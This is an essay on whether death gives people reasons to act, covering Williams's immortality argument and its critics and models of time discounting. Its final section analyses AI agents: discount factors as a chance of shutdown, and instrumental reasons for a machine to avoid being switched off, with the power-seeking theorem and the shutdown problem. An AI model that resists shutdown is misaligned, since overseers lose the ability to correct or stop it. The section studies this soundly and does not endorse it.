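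Lifelong knowledge of death could affect people greatly even if reminders do nothing. A woman might have children at 30, join a church at 35 and buy life insurance at 40, partly because she knows she will not live forever. If a researcher asks her at 45 to write about death, she may have no reason to change her plans, because they already take death into account. She and a woman in the control group would then give similar answers, even though both might have lived very differently if they had never known they would die.

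But this argument does not support terror management theory. Greenberg, Pyszczynski and Solomon proposed reminders of death as a test because a defense against anxiety should become more active when the threat comes to mind. If large experiments find no such reaction, the theory's supporters cannot treat that result as evidence that the defense is always fully active. They need other evidence that people's worldviews and self-esteem depend on knowing about death.

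The effect of knowing that one will die is hard to study, because researchers cannot find ordinary adults who do not know it. Comparing children before and after they understand that death is permanent would not isolate the effect, because children learn a great deal else at the same age. People who believe in an afterlife also differ from those who do not in their upbringing and community. Real changes in life expectancy, like those that followed HIV treatment in Malawi, last much longer than a writing task about death, but they change people's chances of survival as well as their fear of death.

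A more practical test would be to reduce the fear of death without changing the risk of dying. Researchers could randomly offer some people therapy for anxiety about death and others therapy for a different fear, then track both groups' discount rates, savings and goals for several years. If the people who had lost their fear of death saved and planned just as the others did, it would be hard to argue that this fear has much influence on how people plan. Everyone in the study would still know that they were going to die, though, so it would not measure the effect of that knowledge.

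## Would a person who never died run out of reasons to act?

A person who never died would probably always have reasons to act, although she might be bored for long periods or come to care about things that mean nothing to her today. Philosophers who think people need death make a good case that an endless life would differ from ours, but a weaker case that nothing in it would be worth doing. Several of their arguments also fail for someone who doesn't age but can still be killed.

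Experimenters cannot recruit people who will never die, so philosophers imagine them. In an essay for IEET, a think tank on new technologies, John Danaher observes that people in this debate often talk past one another because they mean different things by an "immortal life". This section uses three imaginary women to keep the meanings apart. Vera does not age, but an accident or a murderer can kill her. Iris cannot die, whatever happens to her and whatever she does, though she can still be hurt. Nora has stopped aging and does not know whether her life will ever end.

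The philosopher John Martin Fischer calls a life like Vera's "medical immortality" and a life like Iris's "true immortality". Jernberg, who hosts a podcast on the philosophy of death, objects that anyone who ever dies is mortal. By that definition Vera is almost certainly mortal. If her risk of dying stayed at 0.1 percent a year, she would live another 1,000 years on average but have less than a 1 percent chance of living another 5,000.

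### Williams's dilemma

The British philosopher Bernard Williams began the modern debate in 1973 with "The Makropulos Case". He took the title from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, who has lived for more than 300 years by taking an elixir. The New Statesman's *Is the quest for immortality worse than death?* (2019) recounts that her life has become one of boredom, indifference and coldness. She will die unless she takes the elixir again, and she welcomes death at the end of the play. Williams thought that anyone who lived long enough would end up like her.

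Williams's argument depends on what he called categorical desires, which give a person a reason to go on living. Most desires do not, because a person has them only on the assumption that she will be alive. Williams imagined someone deciding whether to kill herself. Her wish for a warm coat next winter cannot help her decide, because she wants the coat only if she will be alive to wear it. But if she wants to finish a novel or see her daughter grow up, and not just to fill time she will have anyway, she has a reason to stay alive.

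Williams then set two conditions for an endless life that someone could reasonably want. She must be the one who lives it, and it must do something to further the aims that make her want to survive now.

Williams concluded that a person could not reasonably want to live forever, whether or not her character changed. If it never changes, she can care about only so many things, and after enough centuries everything that could matter to her will already have happened. She will then be bored, or detached from whatever happens next. If her character changes whenever her old interests run out, she will keep finding new things to care about, but in 1,000 years she may have no interest in novels or in her daughter, and may love things she would find pointless today. Her present desires then give her no reason to want that future.

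Williams's argument implies that an immortal woman would run out of reasons to act only if her character stayed fixed. If her character kept changing, she would always have plenty to do, but Williams objects that her earlier self would have no reason to look forward to it.

Iris would still have reasons to act even if her character never changed. Categorical desires matter to someone who can choose whether to go on living, but Iris has no such choice. She will be alive next winter regardless, so wanting to be warm if she is alive is reason enough to get a coat. If she lost every categorical desire, she might wish she could die, but she would still have reasons to avoid pain and to prefer good company to bad.

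Vera does need categorical desires, because she could end her life. But losing them would be less terrible for her than for Iris, since Vera could choose to die, as Makropulos did. The New Statesman asks readers whether they would take an irreversible elixir that made suicide impossible. Someone might sensibly refuse that elixir but accept Vera's life.

### Can a fixed character keep finding things to want?

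Fischer replied to Williams in *Why Immortality is Not so Bad* (1994). According to a summary in Against Professional Philosophy (2020), Fischer argued that Williams assumed every pleasure eventually exhausts itself. Some do. A woman who climbs a mountain to prove she has overcome her fear of heights may be delighted and never want to climb it again. But Fischer thinks people can enjoy other pleasures endlessly if they space them out, and good food and music are plausible examples.

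Spacing could make a limited number of pleasures last forever. Suppose a piece of music becomes fully enjoyable again after five years. A woman with 260 pieces could then hear one every week without repeating any too soon. But if each piece gave her 1 percent less pleasure every time, only about 37 percent of the original pleasure would remain after 100 repetitions, or 500 years. We can't tell from ordinary experience which case is closer to the truth, because in 50 years she would hear each piece about ten times and lose about 10 percent of her pleasure in it, which she might not notice.

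Many people who have finished their careers and raised their children seem glad to go on living for meals, music and company. A defender of Williams could answer that nobody stays alive for a good dinner, but that may be true of any single dinner without being true of all these pleasures together.

*Immortality and Boredom* (Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin, 2014) distinguishes self-focused desires, such as wanting a warm cookie, from other-focused ones, such as wanting one's child to enjoy a cookie. Boredom does not remove a reason to help somebody. A teacher who has taught 10,000 children to read may be tired of teaching the alphabet and still want the next child to learn it. She cannot use up such desires by satisfying them as long as new people arrive who need help.

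Other critics think that even some self-focused desires have no end. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) gives the example of a scientist who wants to discover how the universe works and never learns everything, and also mentions the desires for love, friendship and self-improvement. Williams had anticipated the example of the scholar, and doubted that study would stay as fulfilling for someone who could do or imagine nothing else. But an endless life need not consist only of study. A scientist who tires of physics could garden for a century and then return to it.

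Forgetting could renew old desires too. If Vera forgot a novel after 200 years, she could read it again with as much curiosity as before. *Value in Very Long Lives* (Greene, 2017) lists fading memory as one of three features that keep a very long life worth living. The others are some ignorance of the future, which leaves a person with things to find out, and scarcity of time, which Greene thinks is possible without death.

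However, forgetting raises the other problem in Williams's dilemma. If Vera forgot everything she had done and everyone she had loved, she would have new desires but little connection to her earlier self. Derek Parfit's work on connections between selves bears on how much this matters. Forgetting helps most if she loses details, such as the plot of a novel, but keeps her friendships and commitments.

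### Would a changed person's future be worth wanting?

Ordinary people also change a great deal. A girl of eight may want a pony more than anything, and at 60 she may care about her garden and her pension. Few people would say the girl has no reason to want to reach 60. Perhaps she can want it because each change will make sense to her when it comes, even though she would not choose the result now. If gradual change is acceptable over 50 years, it is hard to see why it would be unacceptable over 500.

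Critics have often complained that Williams demands more of an immortal life than of a mortal one. A. G. Gorman interprets Williams's argument in a way that avoids this objection, but finds that even the best version supports only the weaker conclusion that a few people with unusual psychological traits might enjoy living forever, and that nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them.

That warning is stronger for Iris than for Vera. If Vera turns out not to be one of the lucky few, she can end her life, so she risks only a limited period of misery. Iris risks endless misery because she can't die, and even a small chance of that might be too much for her to accept. So it could be sensible to stop aging but foolish to become unable to die.

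In *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality*, Mitchell-Yellin looks at what people value rather than what they desire, and thinks the main threat to an endless life is that the world will stop offering the things they value. On this view, both sides have concentrated on the wrong danger. A woman who has devoted herself to the poetry of a small language might not have tired of it after 400 years, but by then she might be the only person who speaks the language. Vera, Iris and Nora would all face such losses, as many people of 90 already do. The losses come from living a long time in a changing world, whether or not that life will end.

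None of these writers could test their claims by observing someone who had lived for 300 years. *Immortality and Meaning* (2009) concludes that neither Williams nor one of his recent critics has firm grounds for his claims, and suggests that the whole debate may be conceptually confused. The uncertainty weakens Williams's case more than his critics', because he claimed that everyone would eventually run out of things to care about, while they need only make it plausible that some people would not.

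### Life stages, danger and loss

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that immortality would threaten more than our enjoyment of life, because people could not value things as they do now unless their lives had stages, exposed them to danger and loss, and gave them limited time. According to *Fear, Death, and Confidence*, Scheffler considers it reasonable to fear death, yet believes that we need to die to stay confident that our activities are worthwhile.

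We understand a human life as passing from birth through childhood and maturity to old age and death, and Scheffler points out that each stage has its own tasks and satisfactions. A student's ambition and a grandmother's contentment make sense partly because of when in life they occur. ArtsJournal's *So You Think Immortality Would Be Grand, Do You?* reports his conclusion that immortality is not a coherent desire, because a life without this structure would not be a human life.

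But the stages come mostly from growing up and aging. Vera will die without having an old age. In Greek myth, Tithonus receives endless life without youth, so he grows old but never dies. A woman who stopped aging could also create stages for herself. She might train as a doctor at 200, practice for 40 years and then raise a family. She would lose the sense that it was too late to begin, or that she had reached the last part of her life, but this would not stop her from caring about her patients.

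Scheffler argues that ideas such as safety, health and benefit get much of their meaning from the possibility of harm. The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum had made a similar argument in *The Therapy of Desire* (1994), developing the Roman poet Lucretius's idea that life is like a banquet, which has a natural end. According to Fischer (1999), in *Contribution on Martha Nussbaum's The Therapy of Desire*, she argued that courage is a way of acting in the face of death, that moderation matters because excess can make people ill and eventually kill them, and that justice and generosity concern the distribution of things people need to survive, such as food. Nussbaum thought that if children could survive without parents and citizens without a city, human relationships would become optional and playful, like those of Homer's gods.

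Fischer replies that people can be brave in the face of horrible pain, disfigurement, financial ruin or separation from those they love. Children who could not die would still need parents to protect them from injury and distress. People would still have to decide who gets food, because a person who could not starve to death could still be hungry. A couple would have good reason to work on their marriage, because its failure would hurt them, perhaps indefinitely.

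Fischer also gives a lighter example from his own profession. Getting a paper into a leading journal could still mean something to a philosopher who had forever to try, because it would still be difficult, perhaps more so with more philosophers competing. Philosophers could face any number of rejections. They might also raise their standards, so that an immortal with only one paper in *The Journal of Philosophy* would be embarrassed to admit it.

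Vera's case is no problem for Fischer, because she faces every danger that we do. She even has more to lose, since dying at 30 would deprive her of 1,000 years on average, compared with about 50 for an ordinary woman. Iris faces every danger except death, and those dangers would be enough to give her a use for most of the virtues on Nussbaum's list. Nussbaum's argument works best against a life that neither woman has, in which nothing could hurt a person or anyone she loved. Such a person would have no use for courage, though she might still enjoy music or want to understand physics.

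Nussbaum later gave up her 1994 argument. In the announcement of her lecture *Long Long Lives*, she calls both that argument and the one by Williams, her former teacher, flawed. She now prefers another argument from Lucretius, which applies to very long lives as well as endless ones.

In 1994 she had also seen merit in Lucretius's point that if people kept being born and nobody died, the world would become too crowded to live in. Fischer answers that people might settle in space or find new resources, which is no more fantastic than immortality. Overcrowding would be a reason against making everyone immortal, but it would not stop an immortal person from having reasons to act. That person might have more reasons, since many hungry people would need help.

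### Limited time

Scheffler's argument about time is harder to answer. In the 3:16 AM interview *Death, Afterlife, Justice and Value*, he argues that much of the pressure to form values at all comes from knowing that we have little time, which forces us to consider what is worth doing. The Templeton Foundation's *The Legacy Paradox* compares this with the political philosopher John Rawls's idea that questions of justice arise only when goods are moderately scarce. If there were plenty of everything, nobody would need rules for sharing it. Scheffler thinks people likewise need values because they have some time but not enough for everything. Nussbaum, too, thought that people would pursue many activities less intensely if they could choose them indefinitely many times.

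Even an endless life would not let anyone do everything. Iris, who will never die, cannot attend her brother's wedding and her friend's on the same afternoon. If she spends the next ten years in Lima, she will miss those years of her nephew's childhood in Oslo, and infinitely many later years will not bring them back. If a stranger is drowning, she has only a few minutes to act. She can make these choices only if she has some idea of what matters most to her.

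How much scarcity remains depends on whether opportunities expire. Suppose ten new novels worth reading appear each week, and Iris reads one a week in order of publication. A novel that comes out at the end of year 100 is the 52,000th, and she reaches it in year 1,000. Her list of unread novels grows forever, yet she eventually reads every one. If novels were all that mattered, she would only have to decide what to read first. But if each novel disappeared after a year, she would miss nine out of ten and would have to decide which were worth reading. Children, friendships among mortals, elections and rescues also offer opportunities that expire.

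Scheffler could fairly reply that Iris would feel less pressure than we do. She could learn the violin now or in 300 years, so choosing to learn it now would be weak evidence of what she valued. He is probably right about projects that can wait. But he also doubts that the same things would still matter to immortal people, because knowledge of death has shaped our values so thoroughly. This does not follow, since a woman who learned thrift in a poor family may stay thrifty after she becomes rich. Someone who became immortal at 30 would start with the loves and commitments she already had, and the people she loved would still need her.

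The argument applies better to someone who had never known death. Her values might be very different from ours, and Scheffler says that we have little or no idea what, if anything, would matter to her. But our ignorance is not evidence that she would care about nothing.

### Death and a life of one's own

The German philosopher Martin Heidegger thought that awareness of death makes it possible to live a life as one's own. In *Being and Time* (1927), he argues that people usually drift into the jobs, opinions and pleasures of those around them. Awareness of death can interrupt this because nobody else can die in a person's place, and because death is certain and could come at any moment. Someone who faces this stops thinking of death as something that happens to people in general. She sees that her possibilities are limited and that she has to take responsibility for choosing among them.

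Heidegger meant a lasting way of living with the awareness of death, which he distinguished from brooding on it. So the failure of brief reminders of death to change people's attitudes is not evidence for or against his view.

Vera satisfies all of Heidegger's conditions, since his account does not require a person to age, while Iris satisfies none of them. Even so, Iris probably would not drift through life. The French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre objected in *Being and Nothingness* (1943) that death is not the only thing nobody else can do for a person, since nobody can love for her either. He also argued that an immortal person would still be finite, because she makes herself a particular person by choosing some possibilities and giving up others. If Iris promises to look after her brother, only she can keep that promise, and she cannot get back the years she spends on it. Awareness of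 death may be a powerful way to notice such facts, but it is not the only way.

### Not knowing whether there is an end

Nora's case separates arguments about how long a person lives from arguments about how long she thinks she will live. The boredom Williams describes depends on the years she has actually lived. If someone with her character could run out of interests in 500 years, being unsure about the future would not protect her from boredom. Heidegger's argument depends on her awareness that she may die. Scheffler's depends on both, since he thinks the fact of death and our knowledge of it have each shaped our values.

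As long as Nora thinks she may die, her reasons to act are much like ours. Suppose she has quarreled with her sister. If she knew they would both live forever, she could wait centuries to make peace. But as far as she knows, either of them might die, so she should do it soon, even if both will in fact live forever.

But her uncertainty would shrink the longer she lived. Suppose she starts out thinking it equally likely that she cannot die and that she has a constant 2 percent risk of dying each year. If she can die, she has about a 13 percent chance of surviving for 100 years. So if she is alive after a century, she should lower her estimate that she can die from 50 percent to about 12 percent, and after two centuries to below 2 percent. She can never be certain that she cannot die, but her outlook will gradually become more like Iris's.

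| What people supposedly need | Vera, who can be killed | Iris, who cannot die | Nora, who does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical desires | needs them to go on | has no choice about going on | needs them if she can choose to die |
| A life with stages | only those she creates | only those she creates | only those she creates |
| Danger and loss | faces both, including death | faces both, except for death | must allow for death |
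| Limited time | yes | no, but opportunities pass | must allow for it, less so as she survives |
| Awareness of death | yes | no | as a possibility that becomes less likely |

The arguments from danger, limited time and awareness of death don't show that Vera would lack reasons to act, because she still has what people need according to those arguments. They fail for Iris because a different premise is false, namely that only death can supply danger, scarcity or responsibility for one's own choices.

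### What surveys could settle

Surveys of attitudes to life extension provide little evidence on this question. MacLean (2024), in *Longevity*, writes that most people would like a very long life, and perhaps an endless one. A survey could test that claim, but it couldn't establish whether the people who want an endless life would enjoy it, because no respondent would have lived for even 150 years.

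The answers would also depend on details that respondents have to imagine. Someone who pictures a life like Tithonus's will refuse a longer life, while someone who pictures one like Vera's may accept. Respondents might want to know whether their families would live as long and whether they could change their minds. Even the answer options offered can affect what people choose, as they did when researchers asked Americans about their planning horizons.

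Wanting more life now is also different from wanting to live forever. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel reasoned that he would always choose to live another week over dying in five minutes, and concluded that he would be glad to live forever. That conclusion requires his choice never to change. Surveys can measure what people would choose this week, but Williams claims that they would choose differently after enough centuries. Someone who chooses one more week at a time also keeps the option of stopping, so her choices show at most that she wants a life she can end, like Vera's.

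Surveys could still test some of the psychology behind the arguments. Researchers could ask the same people at 70, 80 and 90 whether they still had things they wanted to live for, and whether those were old projects or new ones. If healthy people kept forming new projects at the same rate, the idea that people have a fixed store of categorical desires would look less plausible. If the rate fell, researchers would need to find out how much of the fall came from physical decline and the deaths of friends, because an ageless person would not decline physically and might not lose friends.

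## Would an agent that does not age or die be patient?

An agent that did not age or die would probably be about as impatient as a healthy young adult in everyday choices. It would differ more from us when a benefit was many decades away or when its life was at risk. If it did not discount at all and could live forever, it might put things off indefinitely.

### What removing death removes

Suppose Vera, the imaginary woman who does not age but could still die in an accident, has a constant 0.05 percent risk of dying each year. Her life expectancy is 1/0.0005, or 2,000 years. In Yaari's model, this risk adds only 0.05 percentage points to her discount rate.

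An ordinary 30-year-old woman has a 0.02 to 0.1 percent risk of dying each year, so she and Vera should make nearly the same choices about next month or next year, but different ones about the distant future. On Milevsky's mortality curve, a 30-year-old has about a 69 percent chance of reaching 80, while Vera has a 97.5 percent chance of living another 50 years. If a benefit due in 50 years is worthless to someone who dies first, the risk of death reduces its value by 31 percent for the ordinary woman and 2.5 percent for Vera.

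Vera may have other reasons to hurry. If she can earn 5 percent on her savings, she should take $100 today over $104 next year, because the $100 would grow to $105. In a delay-discounting task she would look impatient, although she has no time preference. Rewards can also disappear while she waits, and if she does not know how likely that is, her discounting could be hyperbolic, as in Sozou's model. If a rival has a 10 percent chance each year of making a discovery before she does, she should discount the credit for it by about 10 percent a year, which is 200 times the effect of her risk of death. Impatience might also protect her from threats, as it protected the Farmers from the Sheriffs.

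A long life makes some missed opportunities less serious. If a certain kind of opportunity comes along every 40 years, a woman of 50 who misses one may never see another. Vera can expect about 50 more, so she has less reason to seize the first one.

### Caring about a later self

People may also discount the future because they expect to become different people. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1976 that fewer of our present hopes, loves and ideals will survive into the more distant future, and that if less of what matters to us remains, "it cannot be irrational to care less". In *On Intertemporal Selfishness* (2011), Bartels and Urminsky tested whether self-continuity, the felt connection between one's present and future selves, affects patience.

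In one study, 141 university students read a short text one or two weeks before graduation. One version said that graduating would radically change who they were, and the other said that their identity was already fixed. The students then chose between a $120 gift certificate in a week and a larger one in a year, knowing that one participant would receive one of their choices. Those who read that they would change wanted an extra $67 on average to wait, compared with $51 for the others. But $51 still implies a yearly discount rate of more than 40 percent, so most of the impatience remained among students who read that their identity was fixed.

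People who expect to change might be less patient because they are unsure what they will want. To test this, Bartels and Urminsky ran a second experiment with 118 young adults, who chose between smaller gift certificates in a week and one for $120 in a year. Half had to pick a shop immediately, and half could pick one when the certificate became usable. Those who could pick later were more patient, as expected if people were unsure of their future tastes. But reading that their identity would change made people less patient by a similar amount in both groups, so uncertainty about tastes does not seem to explain that effect. In separate pretests, the texts also did not make people think more about death.

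In a third experiment, researchers gave everyone the same information. They asked 97 students how easily they could think of either two or ten reasons why their identity would stay stable. The students asked about ten reasons thought it would be harder, and they felt less connected to their future selves. When they imagined buying a $2,000 laptop whose price would fall by $250 every three months, they chose to buy it 1.8 months earlier than those asked about two.

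The experiments were small, and several of the main results had p-values of about 0.02, which is not very strong evidence. Bartels and Urminsky note that in 2002 Shane Frederick found no correlation between people's self-continuity and their discount rates. Other researchers have found that people who feel more similar to their future selves are wealthier, but wealth itself could make the future feel more secure.

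If the effect is real, it could matter more for Vera than the risk of death does. Suppose her connection to her future self weakens by 1 percent with each year that separates them. After 100 years 37 percent of it would remain, and after 500 years less than 1 percent. If she cares about her later selves in proportion to that connection, she in effect discounts the future by about 1 percent a year, 20 times the discount from her risk of dying.

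The connection may fade more slowly than that. Lu and Loeckenhoff found that a hyperbolic curve described both self-continuity and discounting better than an exponential one. A hyperbolic curve that also began by falling 1 percent a year would leave Vera with 17 percent of her connection after 500 years. But Lu and Loeckenhoff's participants rated their future selves only up to ten years ahead, so nobody knows which curve would hold over centuries. Many people feel some distance from their later selves even within an ordinary lifespan. In a survey of nearly 6,400 Americans, reported in the UCLA Anderson Review, people rated their connection to their future selves at 68 out of 100 on average.

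An expected change of goals can also make someone hurry, even if she cares fully about her later self. If Vera thinks she will lose interest in sailing within ten years, she should buy a boat now. But she has no such reason to rush to spend money that she could save for whatever she enjoys later. An agent whose goals and character never changed would lack both reasons for impatience.

### Poor foresight can look like impatience

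Even an agent that had fixed goals and valued every future moment as much as the present could look impatient if it could not see the future clearly. Gabaix and Laibson (2017) show this with a model in *Myopia and Discounting*.

She does not know how good a future event will be, so she imagines it. If its true value is *u*, she imagines a value *s*, which is right on average but includes some random error. The variance of the error, a measure of its typical size, grows in proportion to the delay *t*. She also knows from experience that events of this kind have an average value μ, and how much they vary. A sensible forecaster combines the two sources and relies less on what she imagines as the error grows. Her best estimate is

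μ + *D*(*t*) × (*s* − μ), where *D*(*t*) = 1/(1 + α*t*)

α is the variance of the error at a delay of one period, divided by the variance of the events. If α is 0.1 per year, she gives the imagined value a weight of 1/2 for an event 10 years away and 1/11 for one 100 years away.

When the average value μ is zero, her estimate of a reward averages its true value multiplied by 1/(1 + α*t*), the formula for hyperbolic discounting. She would estimate a 3-point reward ten years away to be worth only 1.5 points. An observer who knew its true value would conclude that she cared less about the future, although she was only being careful with an unreliable forecast.

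Gabaix and Laibson compare an agent who foresees the future imperfectly to a driver who sees a pothole in the distance. She would lose 2 points by swerving and 4 by hitting this pothole, but most potholes are small and would lose her only about 1. She sees so poorly from far away that she gives her own impression a weight of only 1/10. On average, she estimates the damage at 1 + 0.1 × (4 − 1), or 1.3 points, which is less than the 2 she would lose by swerving, so she keeps going and hits the pothole. She forecast the damage badly, even though she cared as much about a jolt a few seconds away as about an immediate one.

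The forecaster can also reverse her choices, as a hyperbolic discounter can. She may prefer the later and better of two parties while both are far away, then switch to the earlier one when it arrives. She switches because she now sees the earlier party's value clearly but still gives less weight to her impression of the later one. But she would not pay to commit herself, because she expects to know more when the time comes.

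The model differs from ordinary discounting when typical events are good. If μ is 1 and α is 0.1 per year, an event worth 3 points seems worth 2 from ten years away, but an event worth 0.5 seems worth 0.75, so distance makes the disappointing event more attractive to the forecaster.

Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment in which monkeys acted as if they discounted rewards by 10 percent per second in an abstract computer task, but showed very little discounting in a foraging task with the same timing. A fixed time preference cannot easily explain the difference, but the monkeys may have understood the foraging task better. The model also predicts that people who forecast well will be more patient. This fits the modest correlation between patience and intelligence, although intelligent people may be patient for other reasons. The model applies less obviously to laboratory choices about money,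 where the experimenter states both amounts, so the forecasting error would have to be about how much the money will be worth to the person when it arrives.

A very long life could improve Vera's forecasts, because after 300 years she would have seen the outcomes of many careers, investments and friendships. But she would also have to plan centuries ahead in a changing world, where her experience might be a poor guide.

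### Why an immortal might wait forever

An agent with perfect foresight, no time preference and no risk of death would not discount at all. It would have trouble comparing endless futures. A future with 1 point of happiness a year and one with 2 points a year both add up to infinity, so the agent cannot tell from the totals that the second is better.

An agent that cannot die might also never act. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes a puzzle that the philosopher John Pollock published in 1983 about EverBetter Wine, which improves forever. Iris, who cannot die, owns a bottle. Waiting another year is always better than opening it now, so she never drinks it, which is the worst possible result.

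Hutter (2006) gives a numerical example in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*. An agent can collect a reward only once, and its value at step *k* is (*k* − 1)/*k*, which is 0.5 at step 2, 0.9 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100. If the agent will live for exactly 1,000 steps, it should wait until the last one. The longer its lifespan, the longer it should wait, and an agent that lives forever never collects. Hutter therefore calls immortal agents lazy.

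Even a tiny risk of death solves this version. If Vera's wine follows Hutter's formula, with one step a year, waiting from year *k* to year *k* + 1 multiplies its quality by *k*²/(*k*² − 1) and her chance of being alive to drink it by 0.9995. The improvement outweighs the risk until *k*² reaches 2,000, so she should open the bottle in year 45. If the wine instead improved by the same amount every year, she should wait about 2,000 years. If it improved by 1 percent every year, the gain would always exceed her risk of death and she would never drink it. So mortality gives her a reason to stop waiting only if the benefit of waiting another year eventually falls below the yearly risk.

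### How to rank endless futures

Economists often compare endless plans with the overtaking criterion, under which one plan is better than another if its running total stays higher from some date onward. By this standard, a life with 2 points a year is better than a life with 1 point a year, and drinking the wine in any year is better than never drinking it. But each later year is also better than the one before, so Iris still has no best year to choose.

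The criterion cannot rank some plans. If one plan yields 2 points every year and another yields 3, 0, 4, 0, 4, 0 and so on, the plan with the higher running total changes every year forever. The criterion can also require enormous sacrifices. Iris would have to give up 1,000 points this year to gain 0.001 points every year from then on, because her total gain would exceed the loss after a million years. Vera would refuse, since she could expect to gain only about 2 points before she died.

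Another method is to maximize the average reward per step over the whole future. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) explains that this average stays finite in the standard problems it studies, but ignores anything that happens only for a limited time. A thousand years of misery followed by 5 points a year forever has the same average as 5 points a year from the start. The wine also adds nothing to the average, because it is a single pleasure spread over infinitely many years.

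The long-run average reward may not exist. Hutter gives the example of one step with a reward of 1, then two with a reward of 0, four with 1, eight with 0, and so on. The average falls to a third by the end of each run of 0s and rises to about two thirds by the end of each run of 1s, so it never settles.

The mathematician David Blackwell proposed looking for a plan that stays best for every discount factor close enough to 1. This gives early years a little weight, so the thousand years of misery count against a plan. Dewanto and Gallagher note that such a plan always exists if the number of possible situations and actions is finite. Hutter's version of the wine problem has no such plan, because the wine is different every year and the number of situations is therefore infinite. With a discount factor of 0.9995, it is best to drink in year 45. With 0.999999, it is best to drink in about year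 1,000, and the best year keeps getting later as the factor approaches 1.

Hutter also describes an agent that looks further ahead as it gets older. It gives its *k*th year of life a weight of 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)), so at any age *k*, half of the remaining weight falls on the next *k* years. At 30 it cares mostly about the next few decades, and at 1,000 mostly about the next few thousand years. It does not reverse its choices, because the relative weights of the years stay the same as time passes. Hutter suggests that people may plan in a similar way, but household planning horizons peak at about age 43, so the similarity seems to last only until middle age.

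### A discount factor as a chance of ending

Discounting and death are mathematically interchangeable in reinforcement learning, a method in which a machine learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards. Its designers usually multiply a reward *t* steps away by *g*^*t*, where *g* is the discount factor. Now suppose that the machine values every reward equally but has a probability of 1 − *g* of stopping after each step. Its chance of still running after *t* steps is *g*^*t*, so its expected total reward is

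*r*₀ + *g* × *r*₁ + *g*² × *r*₂ + …

This is exactly the discounted total. The weights add up to 1/(1 − *g*), which is also the expected number of steps before the machine stops. The horizon is therefore about 100 steps when *g* is 0.99, and 2,000 when *g* is 0.9995, Vera's chance of surviving a year. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) notes that people often mistake this setting for one with an infinite horizon, although rewards far beyond 1/(1 − *g*) steps contribute almost nothing.

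The equivalence holds only if the machine's actions do not affect its chance of stopping. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that a fixed discount factor may otherwise be inaccurate. For example, a robot that is more likely to break near a staircase needs a separate description of that danger to learn to stay away.

Designers often choose *g* for reasons unrelated to how long the machine will last. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that discounting keeps the total reward finite in an endless task and guarantees that standard methods settle on an answer. A machine that knows how its environment works can repeatedly update its estimates of how good each situation is, and each update shrinks the largest error to at most *g* times what it was. After ten updates, up to 35 percent of that error can remain if *g* is 0.9, and up to 90 percent if *g* is 0.99. A lower *g* also makes estimates less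 noisy, because they depend less on distant, unpredictable rewards.

Dewanto and Gallagher call discounting of this kind artificial because it is part of the learning method, not the task. They show that the machine can learn a plan that does well in the short run but badly in the long run if *g* is too low, and that it learns slowly if *g* is very high. A designer therefore has to compromise between long-run performance and speed of learning.

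A machine's planning horizon therefore doesn't have to match its durability. A robot that makes ten decisions a second with *g* at 0.99 has a horizon of about ten seconds, even if its parts last 20 years. With the same *g*, a program that makes one decision a week has a horizon of about two years.

Discounting can also make a machine prefer speed when its designers want only success. According to *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), this happens when a task ends as soon as the machine succeeds or fails. Suppose one strategy has a 90 percent chance of succeeding at step 100 and another an 80 percent chance at step 10. With *g* at 0.99, the slower strategy is worth 0.33 and the faster one 0.72, so the machine should choose the faster one even though it fails more often. Setting *g* to 1 removes this preference, and the total stays finite because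 the task ends.

The discount factor describes what the designers reward during training, but the trained machine's preferences may not match it exactly. Researchers can find out what those preferences are only by measuring the machine's choices, as some have done with language models.

### Risking a very long life

A 1-in-1,000 chance of death shortens Vera's life by an average of 2 years out of her 2,000, and the life of a woman with 50 years left by about 18 days. A 1-in-a-million risk shortens Vera's life by an average of more than 17 hours and the other woman's by 26 minutes. If both wanted only to enjoy as many hours as possible, an outing that carried this risk and gave two hours of pleasure would be worth it for the ordinary woman but not for Vera.

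Dangerous habits would do even more harm. If Vera took a 1-in-1,000 risk once a year, her yearly risk of death would rise from 0.05 to 0.15 percent and her life expectancy would fall from 2,000 years to 667. She would also have no reason to become bolder with age, because at 1,900 she could still expect to live another 2,000 years.

But Vera would have a strong reason to be cautious only if she cared about those distant years. At a discount rate of 3 percent, an endless series of equally good years is worth only about 33 such years today, because 1/0.03 is about 33. From the 1-in-1,000 risk, she would lose the equivalent of about 12 days, while an ordinary woman with 50 years left and the same discount rate would lose about 9. So an impatient agent would be only slightly more careful with an endless life than with a human one.

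People do not seem to follow this arithmetic closely, since young adults report more willingness to take risks than older people. If Vera kept the psychology of a 25-year-old, she might live dangerously despite what she stood to lose.

Losses that Vera can recover from should worry her less than they worry us. If she loses savings that take ten years to replace, those years are only 0.5 percent of her expected life, but they would be a fifth of the life remaining to an ordinary woman with 50 years left. She could reasonably start a risky business and still refuse to ride a motorcycle. Iris could ride the motorcycle without fear of dying, but if she did not discount the future, the harm from an injury that never healed would outweigh the pleasure of any number of rides.

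### Staying alive as a means

An agent may have reason to stay alive even if it neither fears death nor values life for its own sake. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) gives the example of a chess program whose only goal is to win. It has a reason to avoid being switched off during the game, because a program that is off cannot win. That reason disappears once the game is over. Categorical desires, in Williams's sense, give a person the same kind of reason to go on living.

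Many different goals could give an agent this reason. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues about an agent that moves through rooms and cannot go back. Going right leaves it more options than going left, and shutting down leaves it none. At any discount rate, and under most assumptions about how likely the agent is to have each goal, going right is more likely to be its best choice than going left, and going left is more likely to be its best choice than shutting down. For example, if the agent could end up in any of ten rooms or switched off, and each of these 11 outcomes is equally likely to be the one it wants most, then it has to stay on to get what it wants in ten cases out of 11. But designers do not choose goals at random, so the theorem does not give the probability that a machine people build would resist being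 switched off.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) objects that an agent can have several goals, and staying on may serve one of them without serving all of them together. A chess program might have the goal of winning but give higher priority to obeying its operator. If the operator told it to stop mid-game, it would have more reason to stop than to continue.

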